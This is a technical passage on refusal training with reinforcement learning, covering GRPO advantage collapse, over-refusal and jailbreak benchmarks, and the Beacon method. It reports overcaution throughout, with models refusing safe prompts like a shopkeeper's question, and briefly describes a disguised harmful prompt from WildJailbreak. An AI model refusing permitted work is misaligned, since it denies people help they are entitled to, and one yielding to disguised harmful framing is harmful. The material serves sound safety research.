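# Reinforcement learning for refusal training in language models: reward design and the mix of training prompts

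## How reinforcement learning trains a model to refuse

A language model learns to write by predicting text, including text about theft, poisons and malware. Without further training, it will follow a malicious instruction about as readily as a harmless one. Refusal training teaches it to turn some requests down. Many developers do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, and a judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or another model, gives each answer a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely.

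A model can make two errors in deciding whether to refuse. It can comply with a request it should refuse, or refuse one it should answer. A question about how to steal people's wallets is a harmful prompt, which the model should not fulfil, while a question about how to keep bacteria out of raw sushi is a benign prompt, which it should answer. A shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for is borderline because it deserves an answer, though it is worded much like a request for help with theft. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang et al., 2024) gives the shop owner's question as an example and counts refusing it as over-refusal, defined as declining to help although a safe and plausible answer is possible.

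A model can err by answering harmful prompts or by refusing safe ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a model that refused every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. Real models separate harmful prompts from safe ones by imperfect cues. One is vocabulary, and the paper found that models refused safe questions because they contained words such as "kill" or "coke". If a model relies on the word "shoplifting", anything that makes it refuse thieves more often will also make it refuse shopkeepers more often. The researchers also tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, with and without a standing instruction to behave safely. Without the instruction, the model wholly or partly refused 1.6% of 250 safe prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. With the instruction, it gave fewer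 unsafe answers but refused 18.8% of the safe prompts.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overcautious because refusing is easier to learn than helping. To score well on a harmful prompt, a model probably needs only to recognise the prompt as harmful and write something like "I can't answer that". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that their early models became over-trained on harmlessness while still under-trained on helpfulness, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

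In the same work, Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to be helpful and harmless with a method that Stiennon and colleagues had used in 2020 to train models to summarise texts. Crowdworkers conversed with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they chose the more helpful reply; in another they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and used its score as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the algorithm they used was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Much of the recent work relies on a later algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. They used it to train a model of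 seven billion parameters on about 144,000 maths questions, which raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### From example answers to scored rollouts

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes TARS, a small recipe that makes the steps of a present-day pipeline easy to follow. TARS starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model that already follows instructions.

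Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any reinforcement learning and trains the model to imitate example answers. Kim and colleagues obtained about 3,600 examples by giving 1,000 harmful prompts to a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, four times each. Each example contains written-out reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers deliberately kept this stage light, with a low learning rate and few passes over the data, and did not require the examples to be perfectly safe. They wanted the model to learn the form of reasoning about a request but still vary what it wrote, because the next stage compares its answers with each other.

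Reinforcement learning then needs prompts but no example answers. Kim and colleagues used 2,000 harmful, benign and borderline prompts. For each prompt, the model (called the policy) randomly samples eight answers, called rollouts, which usually differ. A judge scores each rollout. In TARS, a moderation classifier scores answers to harmful prompts for safety, and a separate reward model scores answers to the other prompts for helpfulness. The algorithm uses these scores to update the policy, the updated policy writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats for three passes over the prompt set. The whole run took five to ten hours on four graphics cards.

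### The update: PPO and GRPO

A reward is hard to use without knowing what the policy usually earns on that prompt. A score of 0.7 is good if the policy usually earns 0.4 and poor if it usually earns 0.9. PPO and GRPO therefore both use the advantage, which is how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

In PPO it comes from a second neural network, the value model, which learns during training to estimate the expected reward from the prompt and the answer so far. Shao and colleagues objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. They also argued that it is hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token (a word or piece of a word), since the judge usually scores only the finished answer.

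GRPO does without the value model. For each prompt $q$ it samples a group of $G$ answers, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the answer receives this same advantage.

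Suppose the policy generates eight answers to the wallet question and the judge rates six of them safe (reward 1) and two unsafe (reward 0). The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each safe answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577, and each unsafe answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.732. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

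The unsafe answers get advantages larger in magnitude because they are the minority. With a share $p$ of safe answers, the formula gives a safe answer $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an unsafe one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Early in training, when perhaps two answers in eight are safe, the magnitudes are reversed, and each safe answer gets +1.732 and each unsafe one −0.577. With seven safe answers, the one unsafe answer would get −2.646. If all eight rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero. This case matters a good deal in refusal training, and the next section covers it.

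The six safe answers in the example all have the same advantage, even if one explains why the model will not help and suggests an alternative, another only apologises, and a third is blank. The reward therefore does not favour safe answers that are also useful. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Molotov cocktails, where a reply that cocktails are sweet would also count as safe. When they trained only on harmful prompts in early runs, the reward soon levelled off, and the model began to refuse benign and borderline prompts too.

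The advantages enter an objective, a quantity that the training algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

where $J_i$, the contribution of answer $i$, is an average over the tokens of that answer:

$$J_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\, d_{i,t}\Big\}$$

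The symbols that are new here have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy, the numbers that training changes, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with those parameters.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the groups of answers sampled for them.
- $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $t$ counts through its tokens (dividing by length has side effects, which a later section covers).
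- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, after the prompt and the preceding tokens, divided by the probability that the token had under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that wrote the answer.
- $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the clipping range, and $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of it.
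- $d_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Clipping limits how much the policy can gain from one batch of rollouts. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in one of the six safe answers had probability 0.50 when it was sampled. If an update raises this to 0.60, the ratio is 1.2 and the token contributes 1.2 × 0.577 ≈ 0.69. Raising the probability further adds nothing to the objective. For a token in an unsafe answer, lowering the probability adds nothing once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, e.g., if an unsafe token has become more likely, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term and the full correction still applies. Clipping only matters when several updates use the same rollouts. Shao and colleagues made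 a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was still exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

PPO has the same clipped term, with the advantage taken from the value model. It handles the KL penalty differently. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) PPO as used for language models subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the objective, which keeps it out of the advantages. GRPO's estimate for one token is

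$$d_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ here stand for the probabilities that the two models give to that token. The estimate is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. With Shao and colleagues' coefficient of 0.04 the cost is 0.008. With the 0.001 of Kim and colleagues it is 0.0002, next to advantages of around 1. Bai and colleagues, who also used 0.001, though with PPO, thought that the penalty probably had very little influence for most of training and might be unnecessary. In refusal training the penalty also cuts both ways. It holds the policy near a model that still answers benign questions, but on harmful prompts it holds it near a model that may still answer those as well.

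GRPO has also changed since 2024, so two papers that name it may use different algorithms. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a common variant, DAPO, again for mathematics. DAPO sets separate lower and upper clipping bounds, averages over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each answer first, and discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. The paper also omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

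### Measuring the two errors

Researchers measure compliance with harm as an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts, often disguised, to which the model gives a harmful answer. The most common test is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, and uses a classifier trained for the purpose to decide whether each answer carries out the behaviour. It also standardises the number of tokens the model may write. Mazeika and colleagues found that this number could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the older practice of searching answers for stock refusal phrases.

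Searching for refusal phrases has a more basic defect, in that an answer can avoid them all and still be of no use to anybody. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a test of 313 forbidden prompts around this problem. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The score is

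$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

so a refusal scores 0, and so does rambling that contains nothing specific or convincing. The researchers compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.484 on average. The StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.012, and HarmBench's classifier, at 0.013, did about as well. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report a still wider gap for one family of attacks, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time by a StrongREJECT-style rubric, and they found that the number of attempts allowed per request alters the rate as well. Attack success rates from two papers are comparable only if the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

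WildJailbreak, a dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), covers both errors. Its test set has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, which disguise harmful requests, and 250 adversarial benign prompts, which have the elaborate framing of a jailbreak but no harmful intent. One harmful prompt in the dataset presents a request for a patient's therapy records as memory research she has consented to. A model that has learnt to refuse anything framed like a jailbreak will do well on the harmful prompts and badly on the benign ones.

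The standard test of over-refusal is XSTest. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one, and added 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about killing a Python process is paired with one about killing a person. Each safe prompt accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the over-refusal rate, so rates of 0.4% and 1.2% differ by two prompts. The definition of a refusal affects the rate more. The researchers distinguished full refusals from partial ones, where the model first declines and then answers anyway. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

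XSTest has also become easy. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B, from 2024, already answered nearly all of it properly. Their OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests into safe ones. It includes about 1,000 hard prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and comes with 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Three language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The researchers estimate that a little under 2% of the prompts that pass such a vote are toxic, assuming that a tenth were toxic before it. An error of that size matters little for a model that refuses half of the prompts, but more for one that refuses only 3%.

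### The trade-off curve

Neither rate means much without the other, so researchers plot over-refusal against attack success (or its complement, the share of harmful prompts the model resists). Each trained model is a point on the plot, and researchers can draw a trade-off curve through the points for several models that differ in one setting. Kim and colleagues, for instance, trained models with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% harmful prompts. Changing the setting makes a model more or less cautious, which moves it along the curve. A better training method should shift the curve itself, so that the model resists more attacks at the same over-refusal rate. Comparing only two models often cannot show whether one was trained with a better method or is just more or less cautious, because one makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other.

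Cui and colleagues plotted 32 models from eight families in this way. The models' rankings by toxic prompts rejected and by safe prompts rejected had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Claude models of the time were the safest but also refused the most safe prompts, while the Mistral models accepted most prompts of both kinds. Because the models differ in size, data and training method, the correlation does not give the trade-off curve for any single recipe. Newer models also tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors, which suggests that the trade-off is not fixed.

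An experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that training on harmful prompts alone is not enough. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general data plus various parts of WildJailbreak, using SFT rather than reinforcement learning. When they added only the harmful prompts, attacks from the test set succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the model refused 54.4% of the adversarial benign prompts. When they added all four types (plain and adversarial, harmful and benign), attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time and the model refused 1.6% of the adversarial benign prompts. The first model resists slightly more attacks, but few developers would choose it because it refuses so many benign prompts.

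For reinforcement learning, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report both errors before and after ordinary GRPO on four open reasoning models:

| Model | HarmBench, harmful answers (%) | XSTest, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21 → 32.56 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05 → 27.74 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 56.98 → 31.89 | 1.2 → 6.4 |
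| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.33 → 18.77 | 0.4 → 25.6 |

The models with larger drops in harmful answers also refused more safe prompts after training. The 8B DeepSeek model refused one safe XSTest prompt before training and 64 after. The Qwen3 models refused very few safe prompts after training, but they also became only slightly safer on HarmBench. This pattern comes from only four models, and the results depend on the benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful answers fell by almost six percentage points on HarmBench but rose from 8.31% to 31.95% on StrongREJECT.

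## Why group-relative training can lose the safety signal

GRPO scores each answer only against other answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns refusal from a harmful prompt only if the sampled answers include both safe and unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary GRPO often leaves reasoning models unsafe, and they propose a modified method, Beacon, to fix it. In their preliminary runs, with eight answers per prompt and a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, about half of the groups for harmful prompts contained only unsafe answers.

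### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose the policy answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, and the algorithm samples $G$ answers independently. All of them are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group contains both kinds with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For $G = 8$, the probability of a mixed group is 0.992 at $p = 0.5$, 0.337 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.077 at $p = 0.01$. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy answers safely 99% of the time also gives a mixed group only 7.7% of the time. Increasing the group size helps slowly. At $p = 0.01$, a group of 16 is mixed about 15% of the time, and a group needs 69 answers to have an even chance of being mixed.

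In a uniform group every answer has the same reward $r$, so the mean is also $r$ and each answer's difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but implementations usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantage is zero whatever the value of $r$. Eight unsafe answers therefore get the same advantage as eight safe ones. Little is lost when all eight are safe, because the policy already does what it should, but when all eight are unsafe, the reward gives no training signal on one of the prompts that most need it. *ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof that the part of the gradient that comes from the reward is then exactly zero. Only the KL penalty remains, if there is one, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

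Little of this is specific to safety. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) uses the same formula for multimodal reasoning, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names the phenomenon for tasks with right and wrong answers. Uniform groups are common in such tasks. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that in a reasoning run with groups of 16, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% were at the end.

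The formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average safety rate can hide a lack of mixed groups. If every harmful prompt has $p = 0.5$, nearly all groups are mixed. If half of the prompts have $p = 0.01$ and the other half $p = 0.99$, the average is still 0.5 but only 7.7% of groups are mixed. Chen and colleagues expect reasoning models to resemble the second case because earlier training has made the models' behaviour consistent. The written reasoning varies between samples, but the responses to a given prompt tend to be all safe or all unsafe.

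The argument also depends on a coarse reward. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) attributes collapse to coarse rewards combined with an increasingly predictable policy. A judge that gives decimal scores will rarely give eight answers exactly the same score, but dividing by the standard deviation then creates a different problem by removing the scale of the differences. Suppose seven unsafe answers score 0.10 and an eighth, also unsafe, scores 0.12. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone safe answer among seven unsafe ones would get under a 0-or-1 reward. If the 0.02 reflects a less harmful answer, the update moves the model slightly toward safer answers. If it is noise in the judge, the update makes an unsafe answer more likely. Chen and colleagues mention this case, though their theorems do not cover it. Graded scores can work in practice.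 *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports that GRPO on four graded qualities, one of them safety, raised the safety score at all three model sizes it tested, although the scores came from the reward model used in training.

### What an entropy bonus adds

Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO also includes an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and the bonus encourages the policy to stay varied so that it keeps exploring. Their second theorem describes what this bonus does on a prompt where the reward gives no signal.

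With all advantages at zero, only the two regularising terms are left to maximise:

$$J = -\lambda_{KL} \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;-\; \lambda_H \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\lambda_{KL}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Collecting the terms in $\log\pi(y)$ gives

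$$J = \lambda_{KL}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H)\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant. Solving for $\pi(y)$ yields

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H}$$

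An entropy bonus makes $\alpha$ less than 1, so likely answers lose probability and unlikely ones gain it. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1.0, which makes $\alpha$ one half, so the policy moves towards probabilities proportional to the square roots of the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer to a harmful prompt, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The square roots are 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100, and dividing by their sum gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. If all three kinds are unsafe, the policy is now just as unsafe but less predictable. Chen and colleagues call this unsafe diversification.

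The theorem assumes that all the answers earn the same reward and that the policy can produce only unsafe answers. Its conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. If the rarest of the three answers is a refusal, its probability under the same formula rises from 0.01 to 0.07, and the chance that a group of eight is mixed rises from 0.08 to 0.46. In that case, the entropy bonus would help recover the signal. The theorem also assumes that the policy can be set separately for each prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on a mixed group for one malware request can change its answers to another.

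As evidence, Chen and colleagues report that on difficult harmful prompts the share of unsafe answers stayed high during ordinary GRPO while those answers became more varied in meaning. They do not report a run without the entropy bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus was the cause. The standard GRPO objective has no entropy term, and *DAPO* (2025), which trains a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, reports the opposite trend under plain GRPO. Entropy fell quickly, until some groups consisted of nearly identical answers. Unsafe diversification is therefore a risk of GRPO with an entropy bonus, but uniform groups can occur in any configuration.

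### Discarding uniform groups, or learning from them

*DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, a procedure called dynamic sampling. Adding this step to the rest of the method raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

In refusal training, the same filter would drop the harmful prompts that the policy always obeys. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, for hard problems in general, filtering saves computation but doesn't restore the missing signal, and concentrates training on prompts of middling difficulty. The paper proposes sampling more answers for the hard prompts instead. Filtering can also unintentionally change the mix of prompts. Suppose half the groups in a batch are for harmful prompts and half for benign ones, and 60% of the harmful groups but only 10% of the benign ones are mixed. After filtering, 86% of the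 groups are for harmful prompts.

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, keep the groups in which every answer is wrong and give those answers a negative advantage. They compute the mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one more answer with the highest possible reward. For eight unsafe answers with reward 0 and an imaginary ninth with reward 1, the mean is 0.111 and the standard deviation 0.314, so each real answer gets an advantage of about −0.35. The method also lowers the advantage of a lone correct answer among eight, from 2.47 to 1.76 in the paper's figures, which use a slightly different standard deviation. They tested the method only on mathematics. With 256 attempts per problem, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.0% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 53.3% for ordinary GRPO. With one attempt, it solved 10.9%, compared with 10.0%.

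For refusals, this remedy is weak because the negative advantage makes the eight sampled answers less likely but does not train the policy towards a refusal, so the probability can shift to another compliant answer. In mathematics, the policy also learns only what to avoid, but a checker will recognise a correct answer if the policy samples one. Refusals are easier in one respect, because developers already know roughly what a good answer looks like and can supply one.

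### Beacon's four changes

Beacon keeps GRPO but changes which rollouts it uses, what else it trains on, how it scores answers, and where it applies the KL penalty.

Beacon filters the rollouts within each group. It ranks the eight answers by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps in advantage and discards the fourth. In a group with two safe answers and six unsafe ones, two pairs contain a safe and an unsafe answer and the other two contain only unsafe answers. The filter therefore discards two unsafe answers, which gives the safe answers more weight in the update. When all eight rewards are equal, every gap is zero and the filter does not help.

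For those groups, Beacon relies on reference answers. Each harmful training prompt comes with a safe answer, including the reasoning before it, and Beacon adds to the objective the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens of that answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning alongside the reinforcement learning, and it pushes the policy towards a safe answer regardless of the rollouts.

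A reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scores each answer for safety, utility and honesty. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score alone. On a benign prompt, it is the lower of the safety score and the mean of all three scores. For example, a needless refusal of a benign prompt might score 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.60 for honesty, which gives a reward of 0.55, the mean. A useful answer with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 gets 0.85. A useful but unsafe answer with scores of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90 gets only 0.30, because the reward can't exceed the safety score. An answer in an invalid format gets no reward. The scheme requires every prompt, even a borderline one, to be labelled either harmful or benign.

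Finally, Beacon adds a KL penalty on benign prompts only, to keep the policy close to its original behaviour on requests it already answered well. The underlying GRPO objective also applies a KL penalty to every prompt, and both penalties have a weight of 1.0. Beacon therefore penalises changes to the policy on harmful prompts too, but roughly half as heavily as on benign ones.

### Results on four reasoning models

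Chen and colleagues trained small adapters (LoRA) rather than all of each model's weights, for 4,500 steps with nine prompts and 72 rollouts per step. They took the prompts and safe reference answers from a dataset that Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had built for a purely supervised method in *ThinkSafe*. To get the refusals, Lee and colleagues gave a model harmful prompts, each preceded by a note saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the answers that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 accepted and fine-tuned the same model to give those answers without the note. The dataset also included the model's own answers to benign prompts.

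Llama-Guard-3 also judged responses to HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak in the tests, while another classifier, WildGuard, counted refusals of the safe XSTest prompts. The average safety error is the mean of the four error rates, so over-refusal has a quarter of the weight.

| Average safety error (%) | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
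| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

Beacon has the lowest error on all four models. The difference in over-refusal is largest on the 8B DeepSeek model, where the GRPO-trained model refused 25.6% of the safe XSTest prompts and the Beacon-trained model refused 0.4%. Beacon did worse than GRPO on HarmBench with the same DeepSeek model, which gave harmful answers to 20.93% of prompts after Beacon training and 18.77% after GRPO. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests rose from 76.08% to 80.64% on Qwen3-8B and hardly changed on the 8B DeepSeek model.

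The training prompts come originally from WildJailbreak, which is also one of the tests, and Llama-Guard-3 selected the reference answers and judged the results. Both facts could make Beacon and ThinkSafe look safer than they are. The choice of judge seems to matter little, because on Qwen3-8B Beacon's error was 2.10% when GPT-6 judged the answers and 1.94% when people did, while GRPO's was 16.45% and 16.78%. Chen and colleagues also ran four automated attacks on 300 HarmBench behaviours, which succeeded on average 1.33% of the time against Beacon, 6.58% against ThinkSafe and 11.75% against GRPO. GRPO's rate under these attacks is lower than its 27.74% on the main HarmBench test for Qwen3-8B, so the two tests are probably not on the same scale.

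### How much the lost signal explains

To separate the effects of the four changes, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different combinations of them:

| Filter | Reference answers | Reward by prompt type | Extra KL on benign | Safety error (%) | XSTest over-refusal (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safe rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | 5.16 | 10.20 | 78.26 | 24.34 |
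| yes | yes | no | no | 2.36 | 14.40 | 78.89 | 49.74 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 5.42 | 1.40 | 79.21 | 50.46 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 4.68 | 1.60 | 79.45 | 50.38 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 2.04 | 7.80 | 79.96 | 50.32 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 2.25 | 6.60 | 79.94 | 50.34 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.88 | 1.20 | 80.64 | 50.64 |

The differences are clearest in the over-refusal column. With only the filter and the reference answers, the model refused 14.4% of safe prompts. Adding either the reward by prompt type or the extra KL penalty roughly halved this rate, and adding both reduced it to 1.2%.

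The safety column equals the average over the four benchmarks in the last row, but not in the second, where over-refusal of 14.40% on XSTest would alone add 3.60 points to the average and the table gives 2.36%. Some rows may therefore leave XSTest out, so small differences between rows in this column mean little.

If the column is taken at face value, the reference answers play a modest role. In theory they are the most important of the four changes, since only they supply a safe direction when all eight rewards are equal. Yet leaving them out raises the error by only 2.8 points, from 1.88% to 4.68%. The full gap between GRPO and Beacon is 13.64 points, so nearly four fifths of the improvement remains without them. ThinkSafe, which uses imitation without any reinforcement learning, does about as well, with an error of 4.50% on the same model. Reinforcement learning and imitation each seem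 to achieve most of the gain alone, and combining them removes more than half of the remaining error.

It is less clear why the variants without reference answers do so much better than ordinary GRPO. The filter alone gives 5.16%, ten points below GRPO's 15.52%, although it only discards a quarter of each group. The ablation has no row with all four changes switched off, and Chen and colleagues do not state which reward the GRPO baseline used, so the two runs may well differ in more than the filter. For example, if the baseline used a 0-or-1 reward and the variants used ArmoRM's decimal scores, the finer reward could account for much of the gap. That would still fit the view that equal rewards limit GRPO, but the improvement would come from using a different judge.

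Chen and colleagues point out that reference answers doubled the share of safe rollouts, from 24.34% to 49.74%. But the variant with the other three changes and no reference answers reached 50.38%, which raises a similar doubt. The plateau near 50% is also hard to reconcile with a final model that gives harmful answers to only 2% of WildJailbreak prompts, unless the figure is an average over the whole run or measures something else.

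Chen and colleagues also tested three of other researchers' methods for keeping GRPO's advantages informative. On Qwen3-8B, NGRPO had a safety error of 16.09%, GDPO 16.10% and MDP-GRPO 16.54%, all slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that general fixes for advantage collapse are not enough for safety. This is plausible for NGRPO, which penalises unsafe answers without providing a safe one. But the results could also mean that uniform groups were not GRPO's main problem in this setting.

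The strength of the regularisation may be the main obstacle. The KL weight of 1.0 is 25 times the one in Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* and 1,000 times the one in Kim and colleagues' TARS. If the GRPO baseline also had a weight of 1.0, the penalty would have kept it close to the original, unsafe model even on prompts with plenty of mixed groups. The baseline that first imitated example answers and then used GRPO had an error of 12.49%, compared with 4.50% for ThinkSafe's imitation alone. Either the baseline's example answers were worse than ThinkSafe's, or the GRPO stage undid part of what the model had learnt.

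The differences between models are also inconclusive. The DeepSeek models gave more harmful answers than the Qwen3 models before training, yet ordinary GRPO improved them far more, and its average error was lower than ThinkSafe's on both DeepSeek models. If low values of $p$ were the main obstacle, the least safe models should have gained the least. These results could still fit the theory if the DeepSeek models were less consistent, with intermediate values of $p$ on many prompts, while the Qwen3 models nearly always obeyed some harmful prompts and nearly always refused others. Chen and colleagues do not report the distribution of $p$ across prompts for each model, which would be needed to check this.

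Supervised training provides better support for their central idea. Lee and colleagues repeated their method on Qwen3-8B without the note telling the model to refuse. They sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Training on this data left the safety error at 21.3%, no better than the 19.6% before training, while training on data produced with the note lowered it to 4.5%. A prompt with $p = 0.5$ passes such a filter only 3% of the time, so the training set consisted mostly of prompts the model already answered safely. With the note, Llama-Guard-3 rejected only 0.16% of the model's answers to harmful prompts. Qwen3-8B could therefore write safe answers to almost all of them, and the difficulty was getting it to do so when sampled without the note. The strict filter explains part of the contrast, since a rule that kept any safe answer among the five would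 have found one about 23% of the time for a prompt with $p = 0.05$.

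## Combining safety and helpfulness in one reward

GRPO uses one reward for each answer, so a developer who wants both safety and helpfulness has to combine their scores. The formula matters most on borderline prompts, where a refusal can be safe but still the wrong response.

### Four answers to one borderline prompt

Take the shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and suppose the policy writes four answers. (The scores here are invented.) A blanket refusal gets 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. A refusal that offers alternatives, e.g., general advice on store layout, gets 1 and 0.5. A full answer written from the shopkeeper's side gets 0.95 and 0.9. The last answer also explains how to defeat security tags, and gets 0.1 and 1. With $s$ for safety and $h$ for helpfulness, the usual formulas give these rewards:

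| Form | Reward | Blanket refusal | Refusal with alternatives | Safe full answer | Harmful full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | $s$ | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Equal sum | $s+h$ | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.1 |
| Product | $s \times h$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | $\min(s,h)$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| By prompt type, label "harmful" | $s$ | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
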